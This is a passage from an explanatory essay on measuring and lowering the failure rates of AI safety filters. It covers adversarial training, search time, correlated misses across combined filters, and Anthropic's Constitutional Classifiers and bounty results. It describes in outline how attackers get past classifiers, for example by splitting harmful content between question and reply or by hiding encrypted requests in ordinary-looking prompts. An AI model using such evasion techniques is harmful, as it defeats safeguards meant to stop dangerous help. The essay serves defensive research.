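The cooking app normally rejects about 5.9% of recipes. If that rises to 9.7%, the formula gives a base rate of 5% instead of 1%. But the same rise would occur if the base rate stayed at 1% and the false alarm rate went from 5% to 8.8%. Labelling 100 rejected recipes would show which rate had changed, since about 51 would be unsafe in the first case and about 10 in the second.

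People have to label outputs that the filter accepted to detect an increase in misses, because neither the rejection rate nor those 100 labels can show one. A stored set of known failures helps after an update to the classifier or the generator, but it covers only the kinds of failure that the developers have already found. They need fresh samples of live traffic to find new kinds.

Developers who label a random sample of outputs will find failures from a new group slowly. If they labelled 1,000 accepted outputs a day, they would see an output for the new group about once every ten days, and one of its failures about once every 100 days. They can find these failures much faster by labelling the outputs that a detector marks as unfamiliar. With the detector described above, about one in 1,000 of the marked outputs would be a failure from the new group, so developers labelling 1,000 of them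 a day would find about one such failure a day.

But this only works if the detector flags the group as unfamiliar. Otherwise, the developers again have to wait about 100 days for the first failure to appear in their random sample. By then, a service with 4 billion outputs a day will have produced about 4 million failures.

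## Searching for failures and training on them

Searching for failures is an extreme form of distribution shift, because the searcher picks inputs that make the filter fail. Suppose the cooking app's filter fails on one request in a billion, and someone finds a phrasing that always gets an unsafe recipe through and sends nothing else. Failures are a billion times as common among that person's requests, so the limit W · P(F) on the new failure rate is a billion times one in a billion, or 1, which allows any failure rate.

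Developers can find such failures much faster by searching for them than by waiting for one to appear. At 30 seconds per output, a person reading random outputs of the baseline injury filter would need about 275 hours to find an injury, while Redwood's contractors needed 13 minutes with the rewriting tool.

### Search, label, retrain, repeat

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, have people label them, retrain the classifier on the labeled inputs, and then search the new version for more errors. Their choices at each step affect how much the classifier learns.

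Programs can search for failures faster than inventive people can, but they need a way to check whether an attack has succeeded, since the easiest way to make dangerous text look safe is to remove the danger. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to attack the injury filter and failed. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, had more success with a reward that multiplies a score for how fully the target model answers a disguised harmful request by a score for whether the answer still serves the original purpose. If either score is zero, the attacking program earns nothing. If the scores were added, it could earn part of the reward by turning the request into a harmless one. Another language model assigns the second score, so its mistakes can misdirect the search.

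People still need to check the labels, because attackers often mislabel the examples they write. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had at least three other workers label each example without seeing the writer's label, and discarded about 37% of the examples written to fool a regularly updated model, compared with 30% of those written with no model to fool.

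Developers then have to decide how to mix the misses they find with ordinary data. Each miss is a bad item that received a low score, so training on misses alone would push all the scores up and cause more false alarms. Developers also need to keep some of the misses out of training for testing.

Finally, developers choose how often to retrain. If they wait until they have thousands of examples, searchers can keep using a trick long after the developers have enough examples to train against it.

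### No free lunch

Labelling is expensive, and methods that pick out a classifier's probable mistakes do less to reduce that expense than they seem to. Buck Shlegeris explains why in *Redwood Research’s current project*, where he calls the problem "no free lunch" and admits that he kept forgetting it.

Suppose the cooking app's developers have a second model that is better at recognising botulism risks. They could run it on recipes the classifier accepts and send the ones it flags to the food-safety experts, who would find many mistakes. But the app could also run the second model on every new recipe and reject whatever it flags, which would improve the filter immediately without any new labels. Any method that spots likely mistakes from the output alone could be added to the filter in the same way.

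Once the second model is part of the filter, it is no longer useful for finding the filter's mistakes. If it flags 90% of the classifier's misses, adding it cuts the miss rate tenfold, but it can't detect the misses that remain.

Labeling outputs that the filter only just accepted still works. This method selects outputs by the classifier's own score, so there is no extra information to add to the filter. If the filter accepts anything with less than a 1% chance of being bad, and its scores are calibrated, outputs scored at 0.9% should be bad nine times as often as outputs scored at 0.1%. Scores often aren't calibrated, though, and the method won't find misses with very low scores, such as the unsafe fried rice.

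A second model is also useful even if it is too expensive to run on everything. At a cent per check, checking 4 billion outputs a day would cost $40 million a day, but checking 10 million outputs once would cost $100,000. The developers could then train the cheap classifier to reproduce the second model's verdicts, which is called distillation.

*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system with a quick check on requests and a slower check on outputs. While processing 260 attacks, the system wrote 159 rules for the quick check. The researchers then froze the rules and tried 260 new attacks. The quick check stopped 178 of them (68.5%), taking over much of the slow check's work, and the slow check caught 81 of the remaining 82. The new attacks triggered only 45 of the 159 rules.

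Shlegeris's argument applies to choosing which existing outputs to label. It doesn't apply to people who write new failures, because they have information unavailable to the filter. For example, a contractor who starts with an obvious injury and rewords it until the filter's score drops knows that the injury is still there.

### Why the injury filter gained so little

Redwood's contractors wrote new failures, which yielded nearly 19,000 extra examples including paraphrases, but the filter still did no better on ordinary stories. dmz offers several explanations for this.

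Most of the attacks were borderline, so the training data had few blatant but disguised injuries, like the exploding eyes that later got past the filter. dmz thought it would have helped to reward contractors for finding the most blatant failures and to give them better tools for the search.

The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with its final tool. Many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, so the classifier may have had only a few different things to learn from thousands of examples. If the team had collected attacks in many small batches and updated the classifier after each one, the old tricks would have stopped working and the contractors would have had to find new ones.

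The third explanation, which dmz suspected, is that the classifier learned a shortcut and recognised the attacks instead of the injuries. More rounds might have fixed this too. Once attacks with telltale signs stopped working, contractors would have had to write attacks that looked like ordinary stories, and the classifier could only have caught those by detecting the injury.

Redwood didn't rerun the project with these changes, so the explanations remain educated guesses. Developers could check for the third problem by writing harmless passages in the style of the attacks. If retraining makes the classifier reject many more of these passages, it has probably learned the style.

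### What happens over many rounds

Earlier experiments give some idea of what more rounds can do. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments to detect offensive language. They then asked workers to write offensive messages that the classifier would accept, retrained it on 1,000 of these, and repeated the process twice. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on offensive messages that workers had written without trying to fool a classifier.

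The table shows F1 scores for offensive messages, where 100 is perfect.

| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With 3 rounds of ordinary messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| With 3 rounds of attacks | 78.0 | 83.7 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

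The zeros are by design because workers could only submit messages that the original classifier accepted. Training on ordinary messages gave little protection against the later attacks, which contained less swearing and relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. Training on attacks helped a lot, but made results on the other two tests somewhat worse.

The classifiers also became harder to fool. Workers had five chances to score a point by getting a message through, with two tries at each. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. But when the researchers moved the task into a conversation, the average against the latest classifier rose to 2.89. Workers could now write replies that were offensive only in context, which the three rounds of attacks on single messages had not covered. For example, when one speaker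 said they loved to read, a worker replied that reading the menu didn't count.

Wallace and colleagues collected training examples over 20 rounds for a different task, deciding whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Workers wrote some examples to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round, some to fool a model that never changed, and some with no model. For the first four rounds, the examples written with no model produced the most accurate classifier. By round 20, the classifier trained on examples written to fool the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on examples written with no model. Experts had written the test for this comparison without trying to fool a model.

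Redwood's three rounds fall within the period when ordinary data worked better in that experiment. Three rounds may have been too few, but the tasks are too different to say that 20 would have improved the injury filter.

Even after 20 rounds, errors had fallen far less than a filter for rare failures needs. The best classifier was 84.4% accurate, compared with 93.2% for people. Its error rate was about 16% instead of 21%, a 26% reduction. All the examples were about the same ten paragraphs. On two standard tests with other texts, the three approaches did about equally well, and no better than the model they all started from.

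### Attacks of a new kind

A classifier trained on one kind of attack often resists similar ones. In Redwood's project, adding handwritten attacks and paraphrases to the training data made tool-assisted attacks slower, even before the classifier had trained on any tool-assisted attacks. Developers can't list every kind of attack in advance, so it matters how well classifiers resist kinds they haven't trained on.

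Markasserithodi and colleagues tested whether training on discovered failures carries over to other kinds of attack. They trained a language model to refuse disguised harmful requests, which raises the same problem as training a separate filter. Their attacking program had to find its own attacks, without examples of known ones. They then tried five established kinds of attack that the model had never trained on. They scored each response for harm, with zero for a refusal and higher scores for more specific and convincing harmful answers. The average score fell by 43.2%. Training an otherwise identical model on one fixed family of attacks didn't carry over as well.

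The improvement was uneven. Against an attack that reads each refusal and tries again, the score fell by only 20% to 28%. On one of the two test sets, translated requests worked slightly better after training, with the score rising from 0.040 to 0.115. A set of older, handwritten role-play attacks still worked 27.8% of the time. The model refused none of 100 everyday requests, but it refused more harmless requests that involved fiction or role-play, and its score on a general test of conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model refusing fiction in general, much as the injury classifier seemed to flag text that looked like an attack.

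Another approach is to learn what safe requests look like and flag anything different. *Trust The Typical* (2026) compared a detector of this kind with existing safety classifiers on six sets of attacks, using thresholds that caught 95% of the attacks. The best existing classifier wrongly flagged more than 64% of safe prompts on every set. On a set of direct attacks, the new detector wrongly flagged 15.8% of safe prompts and still missed 5% of attacks, which is far from extremely reliable. Subtle attacks remained difficult for every method.

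### Larger models and more computing power

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers ranging from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. In these attacks, a program added a short string of text to make the classifier change its answer.

Without adversarial training, a larger classifier wasn't reliably harder to fool. When the task was to tell whether a film review was positive, one attack worked nearly every time on the smallest model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

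Model size helped more consistently during adversarial training. Larger models learned more from each attack, and their defences often carried over better to new kinds of attack. Larger models also took more computing power to train, so smaller models improved faster when given the same amount.

Attackers can spend more too. Let D be the computing power that developers spend on adversarial training, and A the amount an attacker then needs to succeed 2% of the time. On a logarithmic plot the relationship was roughly a straight line, which means that

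A ∝ Dˢ

for some slope s. It was below 1 for every model size tested, so attackers could keep up by increasing their spending more slowly than the developers. If s were 0.5, for example, 100 times as much training would force an attacker to spend only ten times as much. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think that large enough models might eventually cost more to attack than to defend. That would require the trend to continue well beyond the sizes they tested.

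### A limit from cryptography

More training can't help a filter that lacks the computing power to recognise what it is meant to detect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, no filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model.

The proof relies on there being many natural ways to write an innocent prompt. An attacker can hide an encrypted request in the choice among them, so the result looks like any other prompt. The encryption key is the answer to a long calculation that extra computers can't speed up. The attacker knows a shortcut. The model has time to do the full calculation, but the filter doesn't.

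The result depends on several assumptions:

- Calculations of this kind exist. Most cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it.
- The filter is much faster than the model and can't see its internal workings.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a message in.
- The model decodes the hidden request and acts on it. Ball and colleagues designed a model to do this, and accept that its behaviour may be contrived.

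They also proved that a filter that checks outputs can fail even if it runs for longer than the model, but the proof relies on outputs whose harm would take an impossibly long calculation to detect. They point out that a filter doesn't need much computing power when harm is easy to recognise. The injuries in Redwood's stories are easy to recognise, so this theorem can't explain why the injury filter fell short. It fell short because learning a reliable judgement from labels was difficult.

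The theorems don't rule out defending a model with a filter as powerful as the model itself, or with probes, which read the model's activations. They also don't limit how rarely a filter can fail on ordinary traffic, where nobody is hiding encrypted requests. They matter in practice for models that nobody can inspect or trust, especially if such a model might cooperate with an attacker. Ball and colleagues warn against dismissing the construction as artificial, because cryptographic weaknesses that looked artificial have later led to real thefts.

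### What search time measures

Because very low failure rates are hard to measure, Ziegler and colleagues proposed two other measures for high-stakes systems. One is the miss rate on examples that people or programs designed to cause failures. The other is how long it takes to find a new failure.

Search time measures how much work a particular group of people, with particular tools and instructions, needs to find a failure. It is useful for comparing two filters if the same people attack both. It also matters for security because an attack that takes a month will deter more people than one that takes ten minutes.

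Searching for failures doesn't give a failure rate. Suppose 100 people attack a cooking app's filter for 40 hours each and find nothing. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the rule of three puts it below 3 in 4,000, or about one success per 1,300 hours. Even this limit is doubtful, because the searchers may all be trying the same few ideas. A new idea could let everyone who hears about it succeed within minutes.

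There is also no way to convert hours of searching into the share of outputs that are failures. Importance sampling can't help, because nobody knows how likely a contractor was to think of a particular passage, or how that compares with the chance that a user will ask for it.

One of the two measures can therefore change without the other. Adversarial training doubled the search time for the injury filter without measurably changing its failure rate on ordinary stories. A long search can also find nothing even when failures are common. If all 100 people believe that frying makes leftover rice safe, none of them will report a recipe for fried leftover rice, even if such recipes are one in every thousand the app serves.

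## Combining several filters

A developer whose filter misses one unsafe output in 1,000 might add a second, equally good filter and discard anything that either one flags. The miss rates multiply only if the filters' mistakes are independent, meaning that an output the first filter misses is no more likely than any other unsafe output to get past the second. In that case, only one unsafe output in a million would get past both, and ten such filters would give thirty nines, the top of the range that Christiano had in mind for Redwood's project.

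### Why miss rates don't multiply

Suppose both filters have a miss rate of p. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss a share p² of unsafe outputs. The correlation ρ measures how far the real share exceeds this, on a scale where 1 means that the filters always miss the same outputs:

ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two filters each miss one unsafe output in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same output about one time in a million. A correlation of 0.1 between their misses raises that rate to about one in 10,000, roughly 100 times higher.

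| Correlation | Unsafe outputs that both filters miss | Chance that the second filter misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.1, which would count as weak in most fields, makes joint misses here 100 times as common as they would be if the filters' misses were independent. The second filter still cuts the miss rate tenfold.

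The last column matters more than the second filter's overall miss rate. Suppose the cooking app's developers can add either another classifier that misses 0.1% of unsafe recipes, with misses that have a correlation of 0.5 with the first classifier's, or a crude set of handwritten rules that misses 20% of them. If the rules' misses are independent of the first classifier's, the rules are the better choice. One unsafe recipe in 5,000 would get past both filters, compared with one in 2,000 if the developers added the second classifier.

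### Where shared misses come from

Filters trained on the same labels learn the same systematic errors. If one in 10,000 unsafe recipes is for the kind of fried rice that all the raters approved, ten classifiers trained on those labels may together still miss one in 10,000. Filters trained on the same data also lack examples of the same kinds of failure, such as the fruit purée with honey.

Classifiers built from the same pretrained model tend to inherit the same gaps in knowledge. A classifier can also share these gaps with the generator. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns of this problem in robots whose safety checks overlap with the models that control them. If the app's generator puts honey in a baby's purée because it has no information about botulism, a classifier built from the same model may accept the recipe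 for the same reason.

Even filters that share none of these things tend to miss the same hard cases. Suppose two in 1,000 unsafe recipes are so confusing that any filter has a 50% chance of missing each one, and every filter catches all the rest. Each filter then misses one unsafe recipe in 1,000. But two filters both miss a quarter of the confusing recipes, or one unsafe recipe in 2,000, even though their errors on the confusing recipes are independent.

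If θ is the chance that a filter misses a particular unsafe item, and p is the average of θ over all unsafe items, then two such filters will both miss a share of these items equal to the average of θ², which is p² plus the variance of θ. That share equals p², the figure for independent failures, only if every unsafe item is equally hard. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Eckhardt and Lee's theoretical work on software likewise showed that engineers can't assume independence as a matter of principle. Filters that work in different ways may do better, because an item that is hard for one may be easy for the other.

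Redwood's baseline and final classifiers each missed two injuries, and both missed the snippet about a "past life". A parallel filter made from the two would therefore have missed one injury, halving the misses instead of cutting them a thousandfold. One snippet is weak evidence, but some overlap was likely because the two classifiers had the same design and much of the same training data.

### Twenty-seven programs written separately

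Software engineers had the same hope decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the versions fail independently.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They weren't allowed to discuss the project with one another. After each version had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million new tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

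Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

Some pairs of versions failed together far more often than others. Version 8 failed 323 tests, and version 20, from the other university, failed 936. If their failures were independent, we would expect less than one joint failure, but version 20 failed all 323 tests that version 8 failed. Version 24 failed 260 tests, but none of the nine versions from the other university failed any of them.

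Many of the shared faults were subtle misunderstandings. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. About half of all the faults involved two or more versions. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, or that testing may remove individual slips and leave the common misunderstandings. If the second explanation also holds for filters, the misses that remain after careful testing will overlap more than the ones developers have already fixed.

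The experiment covered one small program, and the researchers warned that the result might not extend to others. They concluded only that a system with several versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that using several versions is useless. Hatton later showed that multiple versions can still bring useful gains when their failures aren't independent, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

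### Errors that language models share

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, pairs that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

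Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A developer who picks the two most accurate models available may therefore find that their errors overlap more than expected, even if different companies made them.

These percentages can't serve as ρ in the formula, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while a filter has only one way to miss an unsafe output. But they suggest that many of the errors come from shared misconceptions rather than chance.

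Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A filter can reject a bad output that only one classifier catches if a single flag is enough for rejection, but it then also rejects every acceptable output that any classifier flags by mistake.

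The same overlap in errors can distort a test in which one model grades others. When Kim and colleagues ran such a test, the grader accepted wrong answers that matched its own. As a result, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

### Measuring the overlap

Developers can estimate how often two filters miss the same unsafe outputs by running the second filter on outputs that the first is known to have missed. If the second catches 27 of 30, it misses about 10% of what the first missed. If the first filter misses one unsafe output in 1,000, then about one in 10,000 gets past both. With only three joint misses, however, the 95% interval for that combined rate runs from about one in 47,000 to one in 3,800.

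Even this rough estimate requires about 30,000 labelled unsafe outputs, because the first filter misses only one in 1,000. Misses found by attackers are quicker to collect, but the proportion that other filters also miss may be different.

Better filters make it harder to measure whether defences' failures are correlated. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied seven defences for language models and notes that the correlation between two defences' failures is undefined if either defence never fails. Against one model, a safety classifier blocked 96% of the attacks, and the measured correlations between its failures and those of the other defences fell towards zero. A correlation near zero can therefore mean that there were too few failures to study rather than that the defences fail independently.

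Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at extremely low failure rates, and they considered the other arguments for independence too weak to take it as given. A developer who multiplies two filters' miss rates to get one in a million is relying on this assumption. Checking the combined rate directly would take about 3 million unsafe outputs, as many as for a single filter with the same miss rate.

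### Parallel filters, cascades and averages

Developers can combine two classifiers in several ways. A parallel filter rejects an output if either classifier flags it. A cascade runs the second classifier only on outputs the first has flagged, and rejects those that both flag. An ensemble averages the two scores and applies one threshold to the result.

The table assumes that each classifier alone misses 0.1% of unsafe outputs and flags 5% of safe ones, and that the classifiers' errors are independent. The last row also assumes that the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

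| Arrangement | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| Parallel filter | 1 in a million | 9.75% |
| Cascade | 1 in 500 | 0.25% |
| Average of scores | 1 in 160,000 | 1% |

If the two classifiers always gave the same scores, every arrangement would perform like one classifier.

A cascade can't catch what its first stage passes, so its miss rate is at least as high as the first stage's. Developers use cascades because they reduce false alarms and computation. In this example, a second classifier that needs more computation would read only about 6% of the cooking app's recipes. To limit the extra misses, developers usually give the first stage a low threshold, so that it flags anything slightly suspicious. The Gemini probe study also tested a cascade, in which a probe that needs little computation sent doubtful prompts to a full language model.

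Averaging works because the classifiers' random errors partly cancel, but one classifier's confident mistake can outweigh the other's correct score. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, and an unsafe recipe scores 0.5 on one classifier and 0.001 on the other. Averaging the log-odds gives a combined score of 0.03, so the ensemble accepts a recipe that a parallel filter would reject.

### Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers

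Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published unusually detailed results for a combined filter meant to stop people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on the great majority of harmful questions in a field.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a constitution, a set of written rules about which content to restrict and which to permit. The rules on chemistry, for example, permit explanations of the properties of household chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and responses for each category. The team then varied these with translations, paraphrases and known attack styles, and added harmless text to limit false alarms.

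They trained two classifiers on this data. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the response after every token and can stop it partway through. They compare the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but the next may cover them.

Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering prizes of up to $15,000. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on this over two months. None found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions. One attempt seemed to succeed, but only because of an error in the surrounding software, which a better classifier wouldn't have prevented. The software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response.

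The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the team built an improved version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written attacks. The classifiers reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from live traffic, they raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

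This is about a twentyfold reduction in successful attacks, but about 440 in 10,000 still succeeded. In a public trial in February 2025, 339 people who had each answered at least one question spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system. Four got detailed answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

### The gap between two checks

In principle, a harmful exchange had to get past both classifiers, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that they shared a gap because each judged only its own part of the exchange.

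Suppose someone asks the cooking app whether dried kidney beans can go straight into a slow cooker, and the generator replies, "Yes, that's fine." The question and the reply are each harmless alone, but unsafe together. Attackers exploited this by splitting harmful content into innocent-looking pieces or disguising it in the response. Another classifier that read only the question or only the reply would have had the same gap.

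These attacks also made Claude less capable. One lowered its accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. Because one attack reduced accuracy less than the other, the researchers worried that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

An exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the request, replaced the separate checks but took about 50% more compute to run. A cascade was then built to reduce the compute. In it, a smaller classifier screened every exchange and sent about 10% of them to a larger one.

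The final version's first stage is a probe on Claude's activations, which uses almost no compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, which does not process the rest. The system then judges the exchanges sent on by a weighted average of both scores, so it is both a cascade and an ensemble.

In tests on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, averaging the probe's score with a separate classifier's worked better than averaging the scores of two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with a separate classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, even though the probe was trained on similar data with labels from another constitutional classifier. The probe's errors seem to have been more independent because it used different information. However, the comparison covered the ranking of all the attacks, so it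 doesn't give the correlation between misses used in the formula.

### What one success in 198,000 attempts means

Cunningham and colleagues again paid outsiders to attack each system. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
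|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response checks | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system's refusal figure, measured over a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, is far below the 0.38 points reported for the 2025 version. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1% for a larger model, Claude Opus 4. The company has since found another way to make false alarms less disruptive. When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to the less capable Opus 5, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

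The improvement in security is less certain. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, which took some 1,700 hours. If the system were only as robust as the first one in the table, a result this good would occur about 15% of the time. Even that estimate depends on treating every attempt as independent, but attackers often send many variations on the same idea.

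We also can't infer the failure rate for ordinary exchanges from one success in 198,000 attempts. It could be much lower, because ordinary users rarely write anything like these attempts. It could also be higher, because the count leaves out attacks that got answers to five questions or fewer, and any harmful answers to ordinary requests that the attackers never tried.

The result also depends on the attacker. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade that gave as much detail as an unguarded model, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) introduced an automated attack that, in the institute's own tests, also found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier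 for GPT-5.
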